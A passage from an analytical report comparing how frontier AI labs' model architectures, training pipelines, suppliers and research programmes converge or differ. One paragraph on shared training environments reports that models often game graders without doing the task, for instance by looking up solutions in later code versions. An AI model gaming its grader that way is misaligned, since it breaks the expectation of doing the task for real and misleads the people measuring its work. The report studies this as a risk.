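- None of the 100 questions asks which approaches a company tried and dropped, when, and after what tests. Those records would do the most to separate copying from a shared best answer.

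A study also has to choose the distances between methods. Stirling advises using the formula to explore different assumptions, so a careful study would report D under several classifications, such as by architecture, by training method and by approach to safety. If the labs look alike under all of them, the choice of classification doesn't matter much.

For concerns about monoculture, the best measure of distance would treat two research approaches as far apart if a mistaken assumption that ruined one would leave the other working. Shared vocabulary doesn't measure this, and neither do shared authors, which Zhou and colleagues used. Tests of whether finished models make the same mistakes come closer, although they compare the models' behaviour rather than research methods.

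Trade secrets needn't rule out such a study. An auditor could collect the shares and descriptions from each lab in confidence, classify them all the same way, and publish only the totals. With only three or four labs, even the totals could reveal confidential information, since each lab would learn from a sudden rise in D that a competitor had begun to pursue a different approach.

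## How similar the model architectures are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the evidence comes mainly from "open-weight" models, many of them Chinese, whose designs anyone can inspect because the weights are public. *At the base, the architecture wars are over* (2026), from the consultancy newsletter The Integrated Intelligence, reports that the closed models are "widely believed" to follow the same broad recipe, but gives no further evidence. OpenAI and Google have also released open models, gpt-oss and Gemma, which do follow it, though these may leave out the companies' best ideas.

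### The shared design

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The standard design is a "decoder-only" transformer, which predicts each token from the ones before it. It is a stack of nearly identical blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds recent models structurally very similar to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The typical model now has these parts:

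- Rotary position encoding tells the model where tokens are. Attention compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from another, and the encoding rotates each by an angle that depends on its position. The result of the comparison then depends on how far apart the two tokens are.
- RMS normalisation keeps the numbers passing between layers at a steady size by dividing them by their root mean square. It is a simpler version of the normalisation in GPT-2.
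- Gated activations, usually a type called SwiGLU, let one part of the feed-forward layer control how much of another part's output gets through.
- Attention that saves memory. A model has to store a key and a "value" (the information a token passes on) for every earlier token, which takes up a lot of memory in a long document. In grouped-query attention, several attention "heads", which search the text in parallel, share the same keys and values. Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values before storing them.
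- Mixture of experts replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 uses nine experts at a time out of more than 250, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (weights) are active for any one token.

Sebastian Raschka also keeps a public catalogue of model designs. His *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 138 models, of which 96 share keys and values, 36 compress them, and only six, including GPT-2, do neither. Of the 93 models from 2026 in his *LLM Architecture Gallery*, 71 use a mixture of experts.

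The catalogue has no tally for the other parts, but *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes rotary position encoding, RMS normalisation, SwiGLU and grouped-query attention as the community standard, found in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. Position encoding seems to vary the most. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses none, and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling uses a learned adjustment for the distance between tokens.

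These counts overstate the number of independent decisions. Some entries adapt another company's model, such as Fireworks' version of Kimi K3, and the German-English model Soofi S reuses an Nvidia architecture unchanged. Raschka also chose which models to include, so the proportions in his catalogue may differ from those in the industry.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi to GLM

Outsiders can trace the history of some of the similarity through three Chinese labs: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Zhipu AI (maker of GLM).

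| Date | Model | Main step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | Combines latent attention with many small experts |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Scales up the V3 design to a trillion parameters |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Adopts DeepSeek's latent attention and sparse attention |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Compresses attention further |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Uses Moonshot's linear attention in 34 of 45 layers |
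| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in 24 of 93 layers |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3's architecture, and Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, calls Moonshot's Kimi K2 a scaled-up version of V3. Kimi K2.5, which keeps K2's backbone, has 61 layers, the same number as V3. Predicting text doesn't require 61 layers rather than 60 or 64, so the match suggests that Moonshot took the design from DeepSeek.

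The third step is the best documented. Sparse attention reduces computation by using a small "indexer" to score earlier tokens, so that the model attends only to the most relevant ones. *GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, describes tests of several kinds of attention that need less computation. The team took a 9-billion-parameter model, replaced half of its attention layers with each alternative in turn, and trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. On a test of finding information in texts of about 128,000 tokens, the original model scored 75.3.

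| Replacement | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Sliding windows (recent text only) in every second layer | −30.4 |
| Sliding windows in layers chosen by a search | −5.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention | −11.3 |
| A simplified DeltaNet | −8.3 |

When Zhipu tried DeepSeek's sparse attention on another model, the score fell by only 0.35 points at the same length. This gave Zhipu its own evidence for adopting a competitor's method. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because the base models differed. Zhipu also added every method to a model already trained with full attention, which favours whichever method changes the model least. The simplified DeltaNet beat the original by 4.5 points on a different long-text benchmark, so it might have done better overall in a model that used it from the start.

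The report also shows how much effort a promising design can need. In Zhipu's existing training setup, latent attention scored 33.5 on a set of programming problems, against 38.5 for grouped-query attention. The engineers then changed how the training algorithm updated the attention heads, which raised latent attention's score to 36.7, and judged the two designs equal. They might not have made this effort for a method without DeepSeek's reputation behind it.

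Since then, labs have exchanged designs in several directions. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes Moonshot's recent switch to DeepSeek's sparse attention, which 14 models in the catalogue now use, including Mistral Large 4 from France. DeepSeek had meanwhile moved to a new form of attention that, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), needs a tenth of V3.2's memory for stored keys and values when the text is a million tokens long. The model is still a transformer. These labs publish enough for a competitor to adopt a new part within months, so their designs become more alike even as each continues to change. The closed American labs can read the same reports, but outsiders can't see what they adopt.

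### What still differs

The most common departure is to replace most of the ordinary attention layers with linear attention or related "state-space" layers. These keep a running summary of fixed size, updated as each token arrives, instead of a key and value for every earlier token, so their memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. In Kimi K3, the summary is a 128-by-128 grid of numbers for each head. Such summaries lose detail, so designers usually keep some ordinary attention for precise recall.

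Of the 93 models from 2026, 28 are hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers of this kind or with convolutions, which blend neighbouring tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has 45 linear layers and 15 attention layers, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 48 state-space layers and 12 attention layers. Raschka estimates that Nemotron 3 Ultra stores 12 kibibytes per token of text, compared with 93 for GLM-5.2. Of the 138 models in the attention tally, only xLSTM 7B has no attention.

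Alibaba's hybrid design started as a side project, Qwen3-Next, while the main Qwen3 models kept full attention. The hybrid became the basis of the main series in February 2026. One company therefore developed two designs in parallel and later switched to the less conventional one. Defenders of a unified project would hope to see the same happen inside it. Also in February 2026, the Chinese lab MiniMax released M2.5, which uses ordinary grouped-query attention throughout.

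Some recent models change the overall layout. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has 20 encoder layers and 20 decoder layers, rather than being decoder-only, and a separate memory of 196 billion parameters. GLM-5.4 sends each token through 28 of its layers twice, which adds computation without adding weights.

A text diffusion model starts with a rough or blank stretch of text and refines many tokens at once, instead of producing one token after another. Google DeepMind released one, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026. According to The Integrated Intelligence, it produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip but scores below the standard Gemma 4 on every headline benchmark. DiffusionGemma uses the same underlying network as Gemma 4, so most of its parts are conventional despite its unusual method of generation.

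How different these designs are depends on which assumption is wrong. A hidden flaw in linear attention would affect Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 but not MiniMax M2.5. A flaw in generating text one token at a time would affect all three but might not affect DiffusionGemma. A flaw from the training data could affect all four. The hybrids therefore add real variety in how models retain a text, but they protect much less against mistakes about what models learn from it.

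Labs also used to differ in their optimisers, which are the algorithms that adjust the weights during training rather than part of the architecture. The usual choice, Adam, scales the change to each weight separately. A newer one, Muon, treats a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the update across its directions. DeepSeek adopted Muon in V4, after Zhipu had used it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) recommends applying it to each attention head separately, and cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as confirming the benefit. Muon is becoming another shared choice, at least among these three labs.

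### Whether the alternatives are worse

Labs may share a design because the alternatives don't help. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 changes to a transformer with about 220 million parameters, and only about five meaningfully improved it. Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent ran a similar test with newer ideas and larger models. They compared a standard model with 19 modified versions (they count 20 by including the standard model). Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. They scored the models on 12 benchmarks of reading, reasoning and general knowledge.

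Two training runs of the same model score slightly differently because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. To measure this noise, the team trained the standard model three times. Its scores averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. A modification counted as a nominal improvement only if it raised the score by more than two standard deviations, or about 0.42 points.

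Six modifications met this threshold, seven fell within the noise and six did worse. With 19 comparisons and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, so the team also applied a stricter threshold. Two improvements met it: Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero and gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalisation and gained 0.7. When the team tried HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters, training broke down in all three attempts.

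The evidence for HybridNorm was weak because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. In a t-test that allows for this, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is about 11%, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Softpick has better support because the team also trained that version three times.

The results at 3 billion parameters favour the alternatives more than the study's title suggests. The team retrained seven modifications that had scored above the standard model at the smaller size, and all seven beat it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best of them had been within the noise at 1.2 billion. These changes may help more in larger models, but the team trained the standard model only once at this size, and one unlucky run would have made all seven look good.

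Tests on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters can't settle the matter, because two of the changes that did badly in this study are now part of much larger models. Hyper-connections, which link the layers through several parallel channels instead of one, lost 2.0 points at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* reports the same instability in deep networks. DeepSeek's engineers fixed it by limiting how the channels can mix, and used the repaired version in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Zhao, Lu and colleagues deliberately ruled out such repairs by keeping the settings fixed, which made their comparison clean but meant that they tested every new design with settings that suit the standard model.

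Attention residuals, which let a layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers, lost 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 at 3 billion. Yet Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) names them as one of two architectural foundations of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. The company reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but K3 changed several things at once, so this figure doesn't show how much the residuals contributed. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) tested a revised version separately and found that it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 8.2% in a 7.6-billion-parameter model. Size alone therefore can't explain the conflicting results, and implementation details probably matter too. The choice of measure may also matter, since one replacement for standard attention in the Tencent study raised prediction loss by only 2.4% but cut benchmark accuracy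 by 16 points.

The Tencent study also excluded linear attention and state-space models, and its training texts were only 1,024 tokens long. Labs adopt hybrids and sparse attention largely to handle up to a million tokens at a reasonable cost, which the study couldn't test with such short texts. The study supports the narrower conclusion that most small changes to a good transformer don't make it noticeably more accurate.

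### The hardware lottery

An opposing explanation is that other designs lose because they don't suit the available machines. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better. Hardware once held neural networks back. Researchers had the main method for training them by the 1980s, but deep networks became practical only when people ran them on graphics chips developed for video games. Transformers suit these chips well because they consist largely of big matrix multiplications and can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel.

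Hardware influences the architectural details. According to *GLM-5*, DeepSeek chose V3's number of attention heads to suit Nvidia's H800 chip, and that number is a poor fit for other hardware. Zhipu cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger.

Hardware also makes a new design harder to try. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes the low-level chip programs that Moonshot wrote to make its linear attention fast enough to train at this scale. A lab that skipped this work would have found linear attention slow and might have blamed the idea. Moonshot then published the code, so the next lab can try the method with less work. In this case the hardware lottery made the design harder to adopt but didn't rule it out, though only a well-funded lab could have done the work first.

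Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, while most of its competitors depend on Nvidia. If each type of chip led to a different architecture, Google's open models should stand out, but they don't. Gemma 4 is a transformer with shared keys and values and sliding windows, much like models that other labs developed on Nvidia hardware. This is only weak evidence against the hardware lottery, because TPUs and Nvidia's chips are both built to multiply large matrices. A design that relied on a very different kind of computation would be at a disadvantage on both, and its poor results wouldn't show how well it could do on a chip made for it.

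## How similar the training pipelines are

Two labs with the same network design can still train it differently, especially in post-training. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. If so, most of the differences between those models came from post-training.

### What happens in post-training

A base model only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on post-training, gives the example of a model that responds to a quiz question with more quiz questions, because more questions usually follow one in its training data. Four kinds of training turn a base model into an assistant or agent, though labs order and combine them differently.

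| Kind of training | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instructions paired with good responses | A model that imitates those responses |
| Preference training | The model's own answers, with judgements of which are better | A model whose answers people or AI judges prefer |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Problems whose answers a program can check | A model that solves more of them, often after long reasoning |
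| Reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces | Copies of real software, with tasks and graders | An agent that can finish tasks with many steps |

People once wrote most of the examples for supervised fine-tuning, but models now generate many of them. Zhipu's engineers leave mistakes in some of these examples so that the model learns to recover from them, but exclude the mistakes from the loss so that it doesn't learn to repeat them. According to *GLM-5*, they also add answers by human experts, because models that learn only from other models become wordy and formulaic.

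The standard form of preference training comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. If it scores two answers r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes less compute, trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model.

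Labs now disagree about how to grade a model's outputs during training. DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model for V4. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that grades its own attempts against a written rubric while also being trained to grade better. This needs few human judgements, but the model may miss its own errors because the same network produces and grades the attempts. Zhipu combines fixed rules, a conventional reward model and a language model as a judge. Rules cover only simple requirements, a model can learn to exploit superficial preferences in a reward model, and a judge's scores vary more.

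For problems with checkable answers, the usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in February 2024. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward R_i with those of the whole group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. Labs therefore look for problems that their model solves only sometimes. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and their suppliers and heard that a task should have a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and that a lab might discard it once the rate reaches around 70%.

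A simulated workplace can be a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model receives an instruction, such as to make a table of revenue by region, and a grader compares its table with a correct one. Software projects are especially convenient for this because they already come with tests. Zhipu used more than 10,000 software environments for GLM-5, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes how Alibaba produces them on a much larger scale for its Qwen models. Moonshot created 51.2 million temporary virtual machines to train and evaluate Kimi K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Nvidia combines office work, programming, search, mathematics, safety and ordinary chat in one training stage (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

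### How reasoning training spread after o1

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The model wrote a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI attributed this to large-scale reinforcement learning in its announcement, which included graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI published some full examples of the model's reasoning but hid the raw reasoning from customers. It didn't disclose the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems.

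| Date | Months after o1 | Who followed | New public information by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2 | DeepSeek (R1-Lite-Preview), Alibaba (QwQ) | OpenAI's announcement |
| December 2024 | 3 | Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model |
| January 2025 | 4 | DeepSeek (R1), Moonshot (Kimi k1.5) | The DeepSeek V3 report |
| February 2025 | 5 | xAI (Grok 3), Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | The R1 and k1.5 papers |

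The R1 paper showed that the central step could be very simple. DeepSeek took a base model with no supervised fine-tuning and rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. The score of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a small set of readable examples and applied reinforcement learning to reasoning. It then fine-tuned on the best outputs and ran a final round of reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. The company released both the training method and the weights.

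DeepSeek also described two methods that had failed: a reward model that scored each reasoning step instead of the final answer, and a tree search over possible steps, similar to the method behind game-playing programs. Outsiders usually lack such evidence about abandoned alternatives. But these results came from one lab's attempts, and a competitor who read about them had less reason to try the same methods.

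The timing suggests that the followers imitated o1's goal but worked out much of the method themselves. They all released their models after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, several within five months of each other. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once someone had shown it was possible. But DeepSeek already had GRPO seven months before o1, and OpenAI had published too little for anyone to copy its method.

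DeepSeek and Moonshot released their papers on the same day, 20 January 2025, so neither could have used the other's. Both rewarded the final answer and used neither tree search nor step-by-step reward models, but they updated the weights with different algorithms. The two teams seem to have solved the same problem with the same public background. A similar coincidence happened before R1, when the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab, published Tülu 3 in November 2024 and DeepSeek published V3 a month later. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who had worked at Ai2, points out that the two recipes were very similar, though DeepSeek used more computing power.

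OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. Those outputs could have helped with R1's starting examples, and ChatGPT text on the web may have reached the base model. Neither would explain R1-Zero's improvement during reinforcement learning, when the reward came from checking answers. The American companies are harder to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared five weeks after the R1 paper, probably too soon for Anthropic to have based its reasoning training on it, but Anthropic hasn't published its recipe.

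This spread differs from an information cascade because other labs could see o1's results as well as OpenAI's choice of method, and could test the method on their own models. The labs therefore have good evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable problems works, but much less evidence about how well other approaches would have worked with the same funding.

### Many specialists merged into one model

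The labs that publish their recipes are converging again, this time on multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A lab trains separate specialists in fields like mathematics and programming, then merges their skills into one "student" model. The student writes its own answers, and the relevant specialist rates every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives one number for the whole answer. One version of the rating is log(p_teacher/p_student), where p is the probability each model gives the token. If the student gave a token 50% and the specialist gave it 10%, the rating is −1.6, and training makes that token less likely. If the specialist gave it 80%, the rating is +0.5.

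*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the technique to MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese company Xiaomi described in January 2026 with about six specialists. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten in April, as did Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, over two rounds. Moonshot AI did not mention the technique in its January account of Kimi K2.5, but by July it was merging nine specialists into K3, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort. The first paper devoted to the method, *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), appeared only at the end of June, so DeepSeek must have learned of it elsewhere or developed it independently.

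The shared method probably had several sources. DeepSeek had trained six specialists for V3.2 in December 2025, before Xiaomi's report, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits papers on on-policy distillation from 2024 and 2025 that any lab could have read. The labs also faced the same problem: training on mathematics, code and agent tasks in one run eventually improves some skills while weakening others. Zhipu's GLM-5 used the technique in February for a different purpose, to restore skills that later stages of training had damaged. Xu counts GLM-5 among four reports that converged on the method but applied it differently. In June, Microsoft took a different approach with MAI-Thinking-1, which learns from its specialists' finished answers through supervised fine-tuning, as R1 did.

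Lambert and Timbers also give an organisational reason for the change: separate teams can build specialists at the same time. This might also suit a unified project with thousands of researchers. But Nvidia found that specialists from very different training pipelines merged poorly, probably because they had learned to reason in different ways. A lab that relies on merging therefore has an incentive to make its teams follow the same recipe.

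Some changes may be fashion, as Timbers suggested in the Interconnects conversation. Nvidia got large gains in Nemotron 3 Super from a traditional stage of learning from human preferences, although this had gone out of style. DPO has also nearly disappeared from leading recipes. Lambert's explanation is that DPO mostly fixes small flaws left by cruder training, so it helps less once a lab has refined the earlier stages. Both explanations could be right about different labs, but neither rests on a direct comparison across several companies.

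### Published methods and common benchmarks

Training methods spread through open papers about as quickly as network designs do. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), an October report on a model for command-line work, says that the model's reinforcement learning draws on DeepSeek V4 and on Kimi K3, whose report had come out three months earlier. Ideas can also spread through product documentation. *GLM-5* describes a mode in which the model thinks before every response and tool call, and credits Anthropic's Claude with introducing it.

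Epoch AI argues that a published method does little to help a weaker lab catch up, because the stronger lab can use it too. Suppose one lab has 100 units of computing power and another has 10, and someone publishes a method that doubles what each unit can do. If both labs adopt it, they have the equivalent of 200 and 20, so the gap is still tenfold. If the weaker lab ignores it, the gap grows to twentyfold. Some methods help more at larger scale, which widens the gap even when both labs use them. Publication can therefore make the labs more alike without changing their ranking. The pressure to adopt published methods comes from ordinary competition, which DiMaggio and Powell had set aside.

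Epoch AI also suggests that labs with less computing power have more reason to try risky ideas, since they need the savings and lose less when a training run fails. Labs with more computing power can then copy what works. This would make the smaller labs important to research variety even if they never lead. But Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which have far more computing power, developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models.

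Benchmarks make the labs pursue the same skills. Codepointer compares Kimi K3 with American models on tests of programming and web search. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line, Moonshot reported 88.3% for K3, against 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that sells a coding agent has a strong reason to care about such a comparison. Benchmarks also shape the training data. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on new variations of an OpenAI test of memory in long conversations, and Barber and Denain found suppliers offering training environments based on well-known benchmarks. However, common benchmarks are better evidence of shared goals than of shared techniques.

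### Training on a competitor's outputs

Distillation between companies is a more direct but disputed channel. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

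The smallest of the alleged campaigns, DeepSeek's, may matter most for research methods. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model. A lab that does this can adopt a competitor's judgement of what makes a good answer without copying the competitor's answers.

Anthropic summarized its evidence, such as account data that matched particular researchers, but it is an interested party and outsiders can't check the underlying records. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese expert who replied that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to protect its monopoly. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence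 for the American claims about Kimi K3. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). By late November, Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out, according to a Reuters report cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

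Some use of competitors' models is undisputed. Zhipu wanted mathematics and science problems that its own earlier model usually failed but that stronger models could solve, and *GLM-5* names GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as examples. This would exclude problems that none of the stronger models could solve, so the limits of American models helped determine which problems a Chinese model trained on. In the other direction, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models.

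Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a lab needs by a factor of several. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, while the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can replace a lab's own reinforcement learning, because a model also has to learn from its own trial and error. A lab also can't tell from another model's outputs how its developers trained it.

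### The same suppliers

The labs also buy training material from some of the same companies. Surge, which organises experts to write and grade examples, counts OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among its customers, according to *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*, All Global News' reworded version of a TechCrunch article. Another supplier, Mercor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that it works with "all of the frontier labs". Mercor may be exaggerating, since it is describing itself on an investor's website, but Surge's customer list alone establishes an overlap among the three leading American labs.

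Labs that share a supplier may still train on different data, because suppliers sell some environments to several labs and others to only one. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much. The higher price seems to compensate for lost sales, since a supplier would earn about the same by selling the environment to four or five labs. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a detailed copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000, which would rise to at least $1.2 million in an exclusive deal. Labs will probably pay for exclusivity only when an environment teaches a skill they want to keep from competitors, and accept shared environments for everything else.

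If several labs buy the same training environment and its grader is faulty, each may reward its models for cheating in the same way. Models often find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution in a later version of the code. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to such cheating the most important mark of an environment's quality.

According to The Information, Anthropic has tried many start-ups as suppliers, and its teams or individual researchers often arrange their own contracts, while a central team at OpenAI handles suppliers. Anthropic's approach could produce a wider mix of data, though several of its teams might also buy much the same data. Labs are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret, and this should reduce the overlap between labs.

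### Written rules for behaviour

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave, and both have described ways to train a model on such texts.

Anthropic introduced "Constitutional AI" in 2022. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer according to a written principle and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and Anthropic trained a reward model on these comparisons instead of on human judgements about harm. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. The company says that Claude uses this document to rank possible answers and to generate training examples, including some that help it understand the constitution.

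OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024 and a training method called deliberative alignment that December. OpenAI gives a reasoning model the relevant safety policy along with a request, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers. A second model, which also has the policy, selects the best examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on these examples with the policy removed, so it has to recall the rules. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores the answers.

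Deliberative alignment aimed to teach the model the text of its rules, whereas Constitutional AI originally used its principles only to produce and judge training examples. In its newer account, Anthropic also wants Claude to learn the document, which narrows this gap. The clearest remaining difference is that OpenAI's Model Spec sets out levels of authority and many specific rules, while Anthropic's constitution relies more on explained values and judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. A badly chosen rule might therefore affect only one company. But both methods depend on AI models to interpret the text and grade the results, so a weakness in that step could affect both.

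Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a conventional sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, with rewards from automatic checks and from other models. For its open Gemma 3 models, Google relied on distillation from a larger model that already followed instructions, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) infers that Gemma 4 was trained similarly. This difference in procedure may reflect the Gemma models' small size more than a different philosophy. Google also publishes guidelines for how the Gemini app should behave. Without an account of how these enter training, it isn't possible to say whether Google differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in its method or only in its rules.

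The Chinese labs' training procedures differ. Zhipu trained GLM-5 first on reasoning, then on agent work, then on general conversation, while DeepSeek trained V4's specialists separately and then merged them. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes joint reinforcement learning on text and images. Zhipu's goals for conversation include factual correctness and "emotional intelligence", and it pursues them partly with answers by human experts, whereas DeepSeek relies on rubrics and the model's own judgement. All three labs depend on reinforcement learning with automatic graders, so a flaw in that approach would affect them all.

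## Which research programmes the frontier labs share and which they do not

As far as outsiders can tell, the frontier labs build their main language models in broadly similar ways. But a lab can also fund a smaller team to work on an approach that would remain viable if the standard method failed. These side programmes matter for the merger debate because a unified project would inherit them and could close them.

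### Beyond the main language models

The table gives examples from the labs' own papers and announcements, mostly from 2025. A world model predicts how a scene will change, often in response to someone's actions. Continual learning lets a model keep learning after release, whereas developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it.

| Lab | World models and robotics | Science | Mathematics and proof | Continual learning | Automated AI research |
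|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Genie 3 (interactive worlds), Gemini Robotics | AlphaGenome (effects of DNA changes) | AlphaProof (formal proofs) | Nested Learning (from Google Research) | AlphaEvolve (improves algorithms) |
| OpenAI | Sora 2 (video) | GPT-4b micro (proteins) | Olympiad proofs in ordinary language | – | PaperBench (tests whether agents can replicate papers) |
| Anthropic | Project Fetch (Claude helps staff program a robot dog) | Claude for Life Sciences | Formal verification of software | – | Agents that audit other models |
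| Meta | V-JEPA 2 (learns from video, plans robot movements) | Universal Model for Atoms | – | Sparse memory fine-tuning | MLGym (tests research agents) |
| SpaceX's AI division | Grok Imagine (video) | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (formal proofs) | – | – |
| Alibaba | RynnVLA-001 (robot control) | GRAPE (finds stomach cancer in scans) | – | – | – |

An empty cell doesn't mean that a lab does no such work. SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, publishes very little research of any kind.

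The labs share several of these headings, but many of the programmes only apply the dominant method to a new field. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics by adding physical actions to Gemini 2.0 as another kind of output. OpenAI made GPT-4b micro by retraining a small version of GPT-4o on protein data. A fault in the underlying language model could carry over into either system.

Anthropic's examples all depend on Claude, though one has some protection against Claude's faults. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* web page reports that language models are making it feasible to formally verify software on a much larger scale, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. A separate and much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it, but someone still has to get the specification right.

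Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a better candidate to replace part of the dominant method. During training, Meta hides parts of a video, and the model predicts a compressed description of what is missing. It doesn't predict every pixel, so it can leave out details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, the model compares the predicted results of different actions with a picture of the goal and picks the action whose result is closest. A flaw in generating text one token at a time wouldn't affect V-JEPA 2. But it is still a transformer that learns by filling in gaps in huge collections of recordings, so a flaw in that approach would affect it.

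Genie 3 is also called a "world model" but is closer to a language model. It generates an explorable scene frame by frame, with each frame depending on the earlier ones and on the user's actions. GPT generates text in roughly the same way, with tokens instead of frames.

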